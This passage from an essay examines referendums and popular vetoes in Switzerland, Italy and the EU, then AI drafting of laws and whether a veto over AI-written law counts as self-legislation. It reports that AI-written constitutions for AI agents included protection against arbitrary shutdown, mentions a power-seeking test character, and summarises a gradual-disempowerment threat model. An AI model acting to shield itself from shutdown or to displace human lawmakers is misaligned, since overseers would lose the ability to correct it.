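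Switzerland has had an objection rule since 1874. A federal law takes effect unless 50,000 voters or eight cantons demand a vote within 100 days of its publication. If they do, the law needs a majority of the votes cast. The 50,000 are about 0.9 per cent of the electorate, equivalent to nine people in a town of 1,000. A Swiss citizen therefore starts in Carla's position but moves to Ben's if enough others demand a vote.

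According to Schweizer Parlament's *Erste Referenden*, voters rejected five of the first seven laws that opponents challenged, between 1875 and 1877. One of these laws taxed men who did no military service. Voters rejected it in 1876 and a new version in 1877, but let a third take effect in 1878. The Federal Statistical Office (2024) counts 210 votes on challenged laws up to March 2024. Voters upheld 123 of the laws and rejected 87.

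Most laws never reach a vote. Parlamentsdienste's *Faktenblatt Referendum* (2024), a fact sheet from the parliament's administration, gives these figures for the last four complete terms:

| Parliamentary term | Acts open to challenge | Acts put to a vote | Acts defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2011 | 241 | 7 | 3 |
| 2011–2015 | 247 | 12 | 2 |
| 2015–2019 | 204 | 12 | 5 |
| 2019–2023 | 244 | 21 | 8 |

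Opponents thus forced a vote on 52 of 936 acts and won 18 of the votes. The share of acts they took to a vote tripled from 2.9 to 8.6 per cent but is still small. Voters upheld three more laws in 2026. In March, 54.3 per cent backed separate taxation of married couples. In the summer, 52.5 per cent accepted an amended law on civilian service, the alternative to military service, according to SRF's *Das war der Abstimmungssonntag vom 14. Juli*. In November, voters kept a law easing arms exports, as Deutschlandfunk's *Schweizer stimmen per Volksabstimmung für Lockerung bei Waffenexporten und für weitreichendes Böllerverbot* (2026) reports.

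Collecting the signatures is harder than the small percentage suggests. Bühlmann reports in *Ergriffene Referenden von Jahr zu Jahr seit 2012* that in 2013 opponents of a tax agreement with the United States gathered only 35,264 in the 100 days allowed. He also notes that opponents could not force a vote on a free-trade agreement with China, because the lower house had voted against opening it to a referendum. Parliament can also bring an urgent law into force at once, and voters get no say on it if it lasts a year or less.

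Swiss voters cannot challenge the federal budget either. That limits their control, but it also spares them the kind of threat that Oregon's school boards could make. When the Swiss refuse a law, the old one usually stays in force, so a refusal is seldom disastrous.

### What parliament drafts when it expects a challenge

Kant thought a parliament that never refused anything must be corrupt, and he might have been suspicious of the 884 acts that nobody took to a vote. Swiss political scientists usually have a different explanation for them. On one day in 1884, voters rejected four of the governing Radicals' bills. The Catholic conservatives, a permanent minority in parliament, had learned they could win referendums, and in 1891 the Radicals gave them a seat in the government.

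Leonhard Neidhart, a Swiss political scientist, argued in 1970 that the referendum had turned lawmaking into negotiation. Before a bill reaches parliament, the government sends a draft to cantons, parties and interest groups. Officials then have a reason to change anything that might provoke a group able to collect the 50,000 signatures needed to force a referendum. Pettit calls this inhibitory control. It depends on a credible threat of rejection, which exists in Switzerland because voters have rejected 41 per cent of the laws put to them.

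Neidhart's explanation is plausible but difficult to test, because nobody can observe the law that parliament would have written without the threat. Researchers have compared American states that allow citizens' initiatives with states that don't. Elisabeth Gerber found in 1996 that laws on parental consent for teenagers' abortions were closer to majority opinion in the states with initiatives. In the same year Edward Lascher, Michael Hagen and Steven Rochlin examined a wider range of policies and found no such advantage. Both studies concern the power to propose laws, so they provide little evidence about a veto alone. Negotiation also favours people who belong to an organisation, so the nurse who works nights would probably not receive a draft.

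A refusal can improve a later law if the drafters know the reason for it. In 2021 the Swiss rejected a national electronic identity scheme that would have given essential tasks to private companies. Its opponents had campaigned on privacy and on the companies' role, so parliament had a much clearer idea of what to change than it would have had from the vote count alone. Labud and colleagues report that the new scheme, which the state mostly runs, passed in September 2025 with about 50.4 per cent of the vote.

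Voters can also support a proposal in principle and then reject the resulting law. In 2024 Slovenian voters backed assisted suicide in a non-binding referendum. Parliament then passed a law, opponents forced a vote on it, and in November 2025 about 53 per cent of voters rejected it.

### What the Swiss do with the power to propose

A Swiss initiative needs 100,000 signatures within 18 months, and it changes the constitution if a majority of voters and a majority of cantons accept it. Parliament may not alter the text. It can declare an initiative invalid, for instance because it mixes unrelated subjects, but Parlamentsdienste's *Faktenblatt Volksinitiative* (2025) records only four complete invalidations. Otherwise parliament can advise voters to reject the initiative and put a counter-proposal beside it. Until 1987 voters could accept only one of the two, so people who wanted change could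 split their votes and both proposals could fail. Now voters may accept both and say which they prefer.

Swiss voters accepted only 26 of the 234 initiatives they voted on up to March 2024, according to the Federal Statistical Office. Citizens had launched some 460 initiatives by about 2018, of which 332 had collected enough signatures, according to 1815.ch's regional news report *Neun von zehn Initiativen zum Scheitern verurteilt*.

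These figures leave out what campaigners gain without winning a vote. Between 2007 and 2023, parliament dealt with 90 initiatives that it advised voters to reject. It answered 34 of them with a counter-proposal, and campaigners withdrew 19 of those 34 initiatives. They withdrew only 5 of the 56 that received no counter-proposal. Part of the difference may be because parliament makes counter-proposals mainly to campaigns that worry it or that it partly agrees with. Even so, campaigners who withdraw after a counter-proposal presumably prefer what it offers to a vote.

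Two Swiss votes in March 2026 show how authorship can be shared. Voters rejected an initiative to protect cash, with 45.6 per cent in favour, and accepted parliament's counter-proposal on the same subject with 73.4 per cent (SRF, *Die Abstimmungsresultate vom 8. März 2026*, 2026). Campaigners had put cash on the agenda, and parliament wrote the text that passed.

The second case concerned loud fireworks. Parliament had drafted a milder ban in reply to an initiative, but the lower house rejected it in the final vote, with help from supporters of the initiative. On 29 November voters accepted the initiative, with 59.8 per cent and every canton in favour, according to cash.ch's *Feuerwerksinitiative*. The environment minister, Albert Rösti, quoted in cash.ch's *Klare Mehrheit will Knallerei am 1. August einschränken*, said that parliament must still define a loud firework and decide which events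 deserve an exception within the next two years.

Voters who can propose laws do not always propose consistent or fair ones. In March 2024 the Swiss voted for a thirteenth monthly pension payment each year. In November 2026 they rejected a rise in value-added tax that would have paid for part of it, according to a provisional count reported in Libnanews' *Schweiz* (2026). The two votes don't strictly contradict each other, since the money could be found in other ways, but this is close to what Pettit feared from separate referendums. In 2009 voters used an initiative to ban new minarets, against the advice of government and parliament. A people with only a veto could not have started such a ban, but a veto can also exclude people. In 1959 Swiss men, then the whole electorate, refused women the federal vote, which women did not gain until 1971.

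### Italy: cutting words and staying at home

Italian voters can repeal a law but cannot force a vote on a new one. If 500,000 of them request it, the country votes on whether to repeal a statute or part of it. They can repeal individual words, so campaigners have also used the procedure to write law, though this works only when deleting words from the old text leaves the law they want. In 1993 voters deleted parts of the Senate's electoral law, and the remaining text gave Italy a mostly majoritarian system for electing senators.

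The repeal counts only if more than half of the electorate takes part, so people who want to keep a law can sometimes save it by not voting. Suppose 400 of the town's 1,000 voters want to repeal the watering ban, 300 want to keep it, and 300 don't care and won't vote. If both camps vote, 700 people take part and the ban is repealed. If the 300 defenders stay at home, only 400 people take part, so the vote is void and the ban stays.

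This happened nationally in June 2025, when Italians voted on four questions about labour law and one that would have halved the ten-year wait before foreigners can apply for citizenship. Labud and colleagues report that the government asked people not to vote. About 30 per cent of the electorate voted, and most of them supported all five repeals, but turnout was too low to change the laws. Since 1997 only the repeal votes of 2011 have reached the required turnout.

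Under the Italian rule, silence counts as support for the existing law, as it does under an approval rule in the town, but in Italy this protects parliament's laws from the voters. Parliament can also restore much of what voters repeal. In 1993 voters abolished state funding for political parties, but parliament kept paying the parties under the heading of election expenses.

### The European Parliament: amending without proposing

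The European Parliament, the elected chamber of the European Union, has more power than Ben or Carla because on most subjects it can amend a law as well as refuse it, though the law passes only if the Council, where the national governments sit, also agrees. Like them, however, it generally cannot propose a law, because that power belongs to the European Commission, the Union's executive. A majority of the Parliament's members can ask the Commission for a proposal, but the Commission may decline if it gives its reasons.

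Members of the European Parliament can only approve or reject international agreements, but they have sometimes used that power well. In February 2010 they rejected an agreement that gave American investigators access to European bank-transfer data. Negotiators added more safeguards, and in July the members accepted the new version. They could get a better agreement because governments and the Commission wanted one badly enough to negotiate again.

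Refusal gives members of the European Parliament no such leverage when the Commission has no bill it wants passed. In 2022 the Parliament called for a general right to propose laws. The effect of such a right is uncertain, because national parliaments already have it and still mostly pass bills their governments wrote. Swiss initiatives seldom pass, but a campaign with enough signatures can force a public answer and a vote, whereas members of the Parliament can force only a written explanation from the Commission.

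## What AI systems now do in lawmaking and what is left to people

Consuls, ministers and commissioners wrote the proposals that assemblies in Rome, Paris and Brussels accepted or refused. No country is known to have given this job to AI systems and left its people with only a veto. But AI systems already write drafts for legislators and officials, who are free to change them, and some of those drafts have been adopted almost unread.

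### A water law and a flood of bills

The clearest case of a law written by AI comes from Porto Alegre, a city in southern Brazil. In 2023 a councillor, Ramiro Rosário, asked ChatGPT for a bill to stop the city charging residents for the replacement of stolen water meters. ChatGPT added provisions he had not asked for, including a thirty-day deadline for the city to replace the meter and free water for the household if the city missed it. He submitted the bill unchanged, and the 36-member council passed it unanimously. He did not disclose that ChatGPT had written it until after it took effect.

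Rosário chose the topic and ChatGPT wrote the draft. Formally, this is ordinary representative lawmaking, and the councillors had more than a veto at every step, since they could have amended any line and can still repeal the law. But in practice they did what Ben does when he ticks yes. Rosário told reporters that the bill would not even have come to a vote if he had disclosed that ChatGPT wrote it. He won the councillors' consent by presenting a machine's text as his own, much as Rousseau's founders won consent by attributing their laws to the gods.

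In the United States, congressional staff and outside groups now ask chatbots to write bills. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) reports that congressional lawyers complain about the drafts. According to Townhall's *Congressional Lawyers Buried Under AI-Generated Legislation* (2026), which draws on Politico's interviews with eight current and former officials, the work of fixing them falls on the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into legal text. Realtid's *"Skrämmande": Nu skriver AI amerikanska lagförslag, och de är fulla av fel*, a Swedish account of the same interviews, adds that requests to the office were 72 per cent higher in 2025 than two years earlier. Some errors look small, but a draft that defines "state" as one of the fifty states could exclude Washington, D.C., and Native American nations from a federal programme.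 In June 2026 one member's office published a summary of an amendment that still contained Claude's introductory words, and she admitted that her staff had not edited it.

Most of these officials spoke anonymously, and lawyers who draft bills have some interest in finding fault with AI tools that could do their work. Their complaint may also become outdated quickly as the models improve. But mistakes give the lawyers a reason to read every line. If the drafts were nearly always correct, it would be harder to justify paying people to check them, and a choice that was legally sound but that no member had intended could pass more easily.

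McQue points out in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that no rule in the United States requires a human to draft a law. She also describes AI being used for the fifth step, revising and repealing. Virginia's governor ordered all state agencies to use a start-up's software to search existing regulations for cuts, aiming to reduce them by a third.

### Twenty minutes for a draft rule

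The US Department of Transportation, whose rules cover matters such as aircraft safety, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals, plans to use AI far more systematically. Salon's *Trump administration plans to write regulations using AI* (2026), a ProPublica investigation, describes a demonstration to staff of rule drafting with Google's Gemini. At a later meeting, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that drafting a rule should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule should go from idea to White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to notes of the meeting. A staff member briefed on the matter said that the department had already used AI to draft one aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

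Under this plan, officials still choose the subject, and American law gives other people several ways to interfere. An agency must normally publish a proposed rule, take comments from the public, and justify the final version in detail (Ascher 2026, *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*). Courts can set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious." Congress can overturn a new rule if the president signs its resolution. Anyone with an interest can petition an agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule, although the agency may refuse. An American who lives under such rules therefore has many of Pettit's editorial powers and a weak form of initiative, but no vote on the text, which is the only one of these powers that Ben has.

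These powers work only if somebody takes the objections seriously. According to Salon, the presenter at the demonstration called most of the explanatory text that accompanies rules "word salad" that Gemini could supply. Yet agencies use that text to explain why they rejected objections, so it is one of the few places where a government owes citizens reasons. Ascher reports that officials hope to hand over 80 to 90 per cent of the work to AI and expect people to do little more than monitor "AI-to-AI interactions," while staff fear becoming proofreaders. Newhouse (2026) reports in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* that by July 2026 concern was growing that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

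### Two announcements

In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan that comes closer to giving AI the first three steps. A new office would connect federal and local laws with court rulings and data on public services, and an AI system would use this record to draft laws and regularly suggest changes to existing ones. The government forecast that lawmaking could become up to 70 per cent faster. A council of elected and appointed members reviews federal laws there, but the rulers of the seven emirates can override it. Residents, most of whom are foreigners without political rights, cannot refuse a law, and they would have no control over the AI system, just as they have none over the current drafters.

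Albania's AI "minister" has no part in making laws. Diella began as a virtual assistant on the government's website. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, gave it the title and a role in public procurement, saying it would keep tenders free of corruption. The president's decree made Rama responsible for it. Gregory asked what prevents a supposedly infallible machine from going wrong, and Diella depends on the prime minister and a state computing agency for that. In December 2025 prosecutors accused heads of that agency of rigging tenders.

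The table sets out who takes each step in the cases that concern lawmaking.

| | Topic | Draft | Amendment | Decision | Repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porto Alegre, enacted 2023 | a councillor | ChatGPT | councillors, who changed nothing | council | council |
| Bills in the US House, in use | members | staff, sometimes with chatbots | lawyers and members | Congress and the president | Congress and the president |
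| US transport rules, planned | officials | Gemini | officials, after public comment | officials, subject to courts and Congress | officials, courts or Congress |
| Emirati laws, announced 2025 | government, with AI suggestions | AI system | officials | rulers | rulers, with AI suggestions |

Citizens do not vote on the text in any of these cases. In Brazil and the United States they can vote out at least some of the people who approved it, but Ben and Carla cannot vote out their drafters.

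### Software that reads what the public says

Governments also use AI at the third step, where people discuss a draft and try to change it. A 2025 review of the British water industry received more than 50,000 responses from the public. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, reports that a government tool called Consult sorted them into themes in about two hours for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the work. That is about a second and a half per response, so the experts presumably checked the themes or a sample. A civil servant who had to read everything might have skimmed too, but would have seen the occasional response that fitted no theme.

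The Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments and spot those meant only to cause delay. In New Zealand, the office that drafts the country's laws has tested AI on the notes that explain bills clause by clause. People still make the decisions, but these uses affect which arguments and explanations reach them.

AI can also help people outside government. In Estonia, a member of the public built an AI tool that looks for mistakes in legislation, and it found an error that let online casinos avoid tax, at a cost of about €2 million a month. The prime minister then urged parliament to consider such tools. The tool's builder is a very good example of an editor in Pettit's sense, but still needed somebody in power to act on the discovery.

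### A machine named after Habermas

The best-known attempt to draft with AI while giving people more than a veto is the "Habermas Machine." Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, described it in *Science* in October 2024. It helps a small group that disagrees about a political question find a statement its members can support, but it does not write laws.

Each member first writes an opinion. One language model uses these opinions to write many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings, as in an election, and shows the group the top statements. The members rank these themselves and then write criticisms of the winner. The system drafts new statements based on the criticisms, and the members rank those as well.

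The experiments had 5,734 participants in total. When they compared the system's statements with human mediators' statements, they preferred the system's 56 per cent of the time, a real but modest advantage. Outside judges rated the system's statements clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average, and the researchers found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the British population.

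If the town drafted its water rules this way, Ben would have more than a veto. He could write at the start that heavy users should pay more, and say afterwards that the draft had left this out. He would also choose among several texts, though somebody else would still pick the question. The agenda-setter would be different too, because the system is designed to find statements that the group will like. On the water scale, where the middle resident wants 50, it would propose something near 50 whatever the reversion was. But its designers gave it that aim, and residents cannot check that they haven't changed it. The system also discards most of its drafts based on predicted rankings, so residents might never see a text they would have preferred.

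The system does less than its name suggests. Habermas's discourse principle requires that the people affected could agree as participants in a discussion, but here they write to a machine that writes back to all of them. Nobody has to answer Ana when she asks why a green lawn matters more than a full reservoir. The researchers noted that the system doesn't check facts, keep people on the subject or moderate a debate. In *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, Reber (2025) criticizes most platforms of this general kind as an "engineers' democracy" that offers "improved surveys rather than deliberative tools."

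This criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that people learn nothing from the exchange. Participants often changed their views, and a person who reads a statement that includes her opponents' reasons has at least encountered them. A busy town might accept a good survey in place of a discussion that nobody would attend, but a survey only collects opinions and doesn't oblige anyone to answer an argument.

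In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) make a broader objection. They group experiments of this kind by whether language models summarise what people say, combine their opinions, stand in for them, or run the discussion. In one experiment that combined opinions, GPT-4 wrote new statements that it predicted people would support, and 84 per cent of participants said the one assigned to them captured their view excellently or exceptionally. Lazar and Manuali still conclude that models should be kept well away from formal decisions. They argue that people need fair and transparent procedures where power is unequal and disagreement is deep, and that some parts of democracy are valuable in themselves and lose that value when a machine does them. They would instead use models in the informal public sphere, to help people find information, organise and hold leaders to account.

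Their third group matters most for the veto. Researchers have used survey data from Brazil's 2022 election to train models to predict individuals' political preferences, so that the models could stand in for those people in collective decisions. A town that adopted this could tell Carla that it had used a model in her place, and that the model had predicted she wouldn't mind the ban. She would then lose the fourth step as well.

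### How closely people check

AI could shorten the 17 working weeks that a resident would need to read a thousand laws a year, but she has to be able to trust it. For *AI-Voyager*, Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues (2026) watched 24 people use an AI system to make sense of two real measures, a New York law on software that public bodies use in hiring and a North Carolina bill on health chatbots. Participants read each text on their own for three minutes, then questioned the system about it for nine. Every answer came with citations that opened the passage it was based on.

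Participants said the citations made them trust the answers, but they rarely opened the citations. One described citations as a way to cross-check the sources and then added, "I have not checked the sources here." The system's suggested questions also influenced what people noticed. One participant followed a suggestion about a rule that chatbot companies keep data for 60 days, and then asked what happens to the data afterwards.

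The study had a small sample of participants aged 18 to 24, and nothing depended on their answers. One said they would choose their questions more carefully if they had a real say. But a resident with one vote in a thousand has only slightly more say than a volunteer in a study, so the low stakes may be realistic. The study was about AI explanations of laws and did not test whether people find faults in laws that AI wrote.

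When asked what they would change, most participants wanted to know how the law would work in practice, including who would enforce it, how a company would get a licence, and whether "AI" included older kinds of software. These are good questions for a drafter, but voters can't raise them on a yes-or-no ballot.

In October 2025 two American federal judges told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that their staff had used AI tools to prepare rulings, and that the rulings, which contained serious errors, had gone out before the usual review. This and the case of Porto Alegre's councillors suggest that the right to change a draft protects people much less when the draft looks finished.

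Public opinion on AI-written law is harder to establish. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Madrid, 51 per cent of Europeans favoured replacing some members of their national parliament with an algorithm. But the survey predates ChatGPT, and people may have been expressing an opinion of their politicians. The question also concerned seats in parliament, so the result is little evidence of whether they would accept an AI drafter that they could refuse. McQue quotes Kay Firth-Butterfield, a lawyer and consultant on AI, who says that we are "simply passive passengers" because nobody has asked the public whether AI should create laws. On that view, the public has not consented to the arrangement itself, which Rousseau would have put to the people before any single law.

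### Assemblies made of software

In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had AI models write a constitution for an imaginary community of AI agents. In each session, a single model played six or seven characters, such as an idealist, a pragmatist and a libertarian, who made proposals, debated and voted. Six families of models produced 40 constitutions with 627 clauses in total.

The constitutions shared a core of familiar protections, including one against arbitrary shutdown. Beyond that core, they differed widely by model. Clauses on freedom of thought and expression made up half of one model's output and 12 per cent of another's. So whoever picks the model partly sets the agenda, and nobody voting on the result would know what a different model would have included.

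Incidental features of the set-up also affected the results. The digital rights expert supplied 36 per cent of the traceable clauses, against about 15 per cent for most of the other characters, apparently because its file came first alphabetically, so it always spoke first. In half the sessions the researchers added a character meant to seek power and oppose the others. In two of the six families, this character voted yes to everything. A debate in which one model plays all sides gives little assurance that anyone could have refused.

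The drafts were weakest on institutions. Of 86 clauses about ending an agent, only 18 specified who may decide to do it, and 27 required due process or something similar without naming anyone to provide it. Thirteen of the 40 constitutions mentioned human beings. The researchers had described humans as visitors to a world that belonged to AI, so their absence from the rest may reflect the instructions more than the models. Ricaud and Galushko conclude that such assemblies can assist human lawmakers but cannot replace them. Their experiment supports this for the models and the debate format they used, which left little room for working out procedures. It doesn't show that a better system would fail, and writing a constitution for software is a different task from writing an ordinary law, such as a ban on watering gardens.

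In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) considers what would follow if AI systems did become good enough. He expects them to write, interpret and administer law, which he thinks would unsettle theories that base the legitimacy of law on its human origin. The self-legislation tradition is among those theories, though Kant's test of possible consent could still apply, since it doesn't depend on who wrote the law.

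### Law that people can no longer read

In the most pessimistic forecast, *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states serve their people partly because of elections and partly because they need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and staff offices, where officials can refuse orders. If AI does this work, governments will have less reason to care what people want. This could happen even if AI systems draft laws well and do not seek power, and even if nobody changes the constitution. They suggest that the closest existing comparison is with states that live on oil revenue and can ignore taxpayers.

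In this argument, law changes in two stages. In the first, politicians still vote, but they rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law says. In the second, AI systems write and interpret so much of the law that it suits machines better than human readers, and people cannot understand or use the rules they live under without AI help. Competition between states encourages this change, because a government that insists on human drafting will be slower than its rivals. Zerzan's thirty-day target shows the attraction of speed, but it is hardly evidence that anyone has reached the second stage.

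Kulveit and colleagues do not measure how complex AI-written law is, and people already need lawyers to understand much human-written law. Using AI also does not necessarily make law more complex. A Vermont legislator whom McQue interviewed uses it to put long bills into plain language for her constituents. Whether law becomes harder or easier to read seems to depend on what the people who commission the drafts ask for.

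The argument about dependence is harder to answer. Habermas's siege and the Swiss referendum both work because politicians need something from citizens. A government that needed neither its citizens' work nor their taxes might still let them refuse laws, but they would have little leverage if it began to ignore their refusals.

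## Whether a veto over AI-written laws can count as self-legislation

Suppose that no government ignores a refusal, that the AI systems draft well, and that nobody tampers with them. The town then has good laws and a veto that works. A follower of the tradition can still argue, in four steps, that its residents are not free:

1. People who must obey laws are free only if they author those laws.
2. People author a law only if they have a part in settling what it says.
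3. A veto lets people keep things out of the law but gives them no part in settling what goes in.
4. So people with only a veto do not author their laws, and they are not free under them.

The conclusion follows if the first three claims are true. All three can be disputed, but some of the objections don't strengthen the case for the veto.

### Which claim to give up

The claim that freedom requires authorship is plausible only if it means that people need a standing part in lawmaking, which they can use when they choose. They need not have personally written every law they live under. Ana did not write the speed limit that her grandparents adopted, and she would have been no less free under the watering ban if she had spent that spring in hospital. Ben and Carla, however, have no standing part in lawmaking.

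Pettit rejects the claim altogether, and if he is right, the argument fails at its first step. But anyone who gives up authorship for Pettit's reasons must also accept that the residents are free only if they have the other safeguards his theory requires, in addition to the veto.

Whether authorship requires a part in the content depends on what we expect of an author. A woman whose solicitor drafts her will has made the will herself, even if she wrote none of it, because she told him who should get the house. If he had instead devised the will himself and told her to sign it or go without one, she could have signed it, but we would hesitate to call it her work. Thomas Hobbes used "author" much more loosely in *Leviathan* (1651), to mean anyone who authorises another person to act. In his sense, subjects author all their king's laws, including those they hate.

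Rousseau's decemvirs called the Romans authors of laws that the Romans only approved. This is a weaker kind of authorship than that of a client who instructs a solicitor, but stronger than that of Hobbes's subjects, who could not refuse. A defender of the veto can fairly complain that the argument against it succeeds here by requiring the client's kind of authorship. He then has to explain why a weaker kind is enough for freedom, and the best explanation would have to be that refusal gives people more power over the content of laws than it seems to.

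The claim that a veto gives people no part in settling the content of laws is too strong. The software chose a watering rule of 90 instead of 100 because of what the middle resident wanted. But it responded only to a forecast that she would refuse, and it stopped at the first rule she would tolerate. A veto sets limits but leaves the drafter to choose within them, and it sets no limits on subjects the drafter never raises.

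### Refusing everything except what one wants

According to a cleverer reply, a veto only excludes options, but people can choose by excluding. Someone who refuses 100 of 101 watering rules has picked the remaining one. Suppose the rules are numbered from 0 to 100 in order of strictness, and the software must put them to a vote one at a time, from 100 down, until a majority accepts one. Most residents refuse every rule above 50 because they know that one they like better is coming. The middle resident prefers 50, so she votes yes when it comes up, as does everyone who wants a stricter rule, since the next offer will be 49. The town gets 50, although the software would have preferred 100 and no resident proposed a rule.

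The residents end up with exactly the rule they would have chosen if anybody had been free to propose one, which counts in the veto's favour.

Refusing laws until an acceptable one is offered works only if the list contains what the townspeople want and they can go on refusing for as long as they like. A law that fixes three things, each with 101 settings, has 1,030,301 versions, and at one vote a day the town would need more than 2,800 years to get through them. Laws are also texts, which don't come in a fixed number of versions. The exemption for vegetable plots wasn't an option until somebody thought of it. Since nobody can list every possible text, some person or system has to choose which ones to offer, and that choice settles much of what the law will say.

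A short list could still be good. Software could write forty varied drafts, more than most town councils consider. Lazar and Manuali doubt that democratic politics lacks proposals, because an open debate will usually produce a wide enough range. But people in an open debate can make their own proposals, which Ben cannot do. Lazar and Manuali also point out that participants who approved of statements GPT-4 wrote for them might have endorsed some other set more, so a high approval rate doesn't show that a list was complete.

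Limiting the number of refusals brings back the old problem. If the town may refuse only two drafts before summer and the third is final, the software can make its third offer 90 when the reversion is 10, and everyone knows it. Where majority preferences form a cycle, as among the three voters of Ali and colleagues, the order of the list can also decide the result.

On this reply, the question therefore becomes who writes the list and who sets the reversion. If the residents could add their own draft to the list, refusal would amount to choice, but they would then have the power of initiative as well as a veto. They could also write the reversion themselves, for example a plain, tolerable water rule that applies whenever they refuse a draft, and let the software try to improve on it. If that rule is 50, no stricter one can pass. The residents would have authored one law on each subject and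 would not need to watch the rest closely. Leaving the constitution to the people and ordinary laws to AI systems rests on a similar idea.

### Five arrangements and four judges

Several stages lie between the bare veto and Ana's full part in lawmaking. The table compares five arrangements, beginning with Carla's. The third adds a power to repeal old laws and a vote at fixed dates on whether to keep the drafters, much like Rousseau's guaranteed questions. In the fourth, residents propose laws, AI systems draft them as instructed, and residents vote. In the last, residents write the constitution and AI systems make all other laws under it.

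Rousseau, Kant and Habermas never judged a veto over AI-written laws, so the verdicts attributed to them here are inferred from what they wrote about human lawmakers. Pettit's is also inferred, and he may disagree with it.

| Arrangement | Rousseau | Kant | Habermas | Pettit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objection rule alone | No. Silence can accept a ruler's command, but a law needs the people's vote. | Yes for now, if a whole people could agree to each law. *Split:* no, if he required actual consent. | No. Residents can neither raise a subject nor demand an answer. | No. One person cannot contest a law, and nobody can remove the drafters. |
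| Approval rule alone | Doubtful. The vote makes the law, but no fixed assembly can dismiss the drafters. | Yes for now. *Split:* a vote is actual consent, but he wanted it to come through delegates. | No. Residents answer proposals and make none. | No. A minority can lose every vote and has no tribunal. |
| Approval, with repeal and fixed review | *Split:* yes if the people need only be gatekeepers, no if drafters may not control the agenda. | Yes for now, and later generations can correct old laws. *Split:* software is still no delegate. | Not yet. The outvoted can reopen an old question but cannot open a new one. | Closer. People can dismiss the drafters but also need courts and an opposition. |
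| Approval, with initiative and drafting on instruction | Yes, if citizens judge for themselves and factions stay weak. | Yes, so long as others carry out the laws. | Yes, if public discussion shapes the instructions. | Yes, with courts to protect minorities. |
| People's constitution, AI laws beneath it | *Split:* yes if ordinary laws are acts of government, no if every general rule needs a vote. | Yes for now. *Split:* no, if the citizens' delegates must make the laws. | No. Citizens must keep making laws to settle what their rights mean. | Only if people can replace the drafters and challenge single laws. *Split:* Bohman would require initiative. |

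Kant's column is the most lenient because his test of possible consent doesn't depend on who writes a law. But the words "for now" in that column matter, because he would not permit an AI legislature that the town meant to keep for good.

The third arrangement comes closest to the procedure in *The Social Contract*, so whether it counts as self-legislation depends on whether Putterman or Scott is right about Rousseau. On Putterman's gatekeeping reading, the town has everything Rousseau asked for except some say in which proposals come before it. Repealing the ban also returns the town to unlimited watering, and residents who want something in between must wait for the software to propose it.

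All four accept the fourth arrangement, because the AI system does the solicitor's job. The residents must still be able to tell whether the draft matches what they asked for, and they can send it back if it doesn't.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a useful way to compare the arrangements, although it discusses how the public might govern AI rather than the reverse. It separates five roles that a democratic process can take over from an authority such as an AI company: informing its decisions, specifying them, making them binding, starting the process automatically, and deciding how the whole system works. Under the objection rule, the residents share in making decisions binding and have none of the other roles.

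Ovadya and colleagues describe five steps up from a company's sole control of its AI system. Letting the public write rules that the company can amend or veto is only the second step, and the company loses its veto at the third. They evidently regard a veto as a considerable power for the company to keep, and if it is, the town's veto is a considerable power too. But they would hardly describe the company at the second step as the author of the rules.

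### A people that sleeps between constitutions

The last arrangement has a respectable history. Tuck, in *The Sleeping Sovereign* (2016), traces the distinction between sovereignty and government from Jean Bodin through Hobbes and Rousseau to the first constitutional referendums. On his account, the people can be sovereign in a large modern state by authorising its fundamental laws and leaving the rest to a government, which in his sense includes the legislature. Walker, a legal scholar who lectured on the book in Florence in 2018, compares the constitution to the rules of a game that the people set and others play. This account does not obviously require the legislators to be human.

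Hobbes, who supplied the image of sleep, also attached a condition to it. Huq's *The People Reconsidered* (2016) retells his example from *De Cive*, in which an assembly of the whole people chooses a monarch and goes home. The people remain sovereign if they will meet again when the monarch dies or on a date fixed in advance. If they can meet only when the monarch calls them, the people "is radically dissolved." An AI legislature never dies, so the town would have to rely on the fixed date. The town could also treat each replacement of the underlying model as the monarch's death, so that no new version could make laws until the residents had voted on it.

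The early referendums show both the strength and the limits of this kind of authorship. In 1778 Massachusetts voters rejected a constitution submitted by the legislature, by 9,972 votes to 2,063. That was Ben's kind of vote, and it protected them because they could carry on under the government they had. The vote blocked a bad constitution, but the good one that Massachusetts adopted two years later was drafted by a convention the voters had elected to write it, and debated article by article in the towns.

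The United States as a whole does worse by Hobbes's test, because the federal constitution lets only Congress and the states start an amendment. Huq notes that this is awkward for Tuck's history, since it means the American people exercised its sovereignty once and cannot do so again of its own accord. Swiss citizens can start amendments themselves, through initiatives such as the one on fireworks, which left parliament to fill in the details. If software replaced the Swiss parliament, Switzerland would have something like the last arrangement in the table, with initiative and a veto added.

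Tuck's critics ask what happens to the people's will when the people are not acting as sovereign. The legal scholar Martin Loughlin, reviewing *The Sleeping Sovereign* in the London Review of Books, asks whether a constitution is supposed to run by itself, or whether representative democracy is a disguised aristocracy. He thinks Tuck follows Hobbes in treating sovereignty as belonging to a particular body, whereas for Rousseau the general will operates throughout the political order even when the people are not assembled. On Loughlin's reading, Rousseau would have regarded many modern statutes as executive acts that spell out a basic law of equal liberty.

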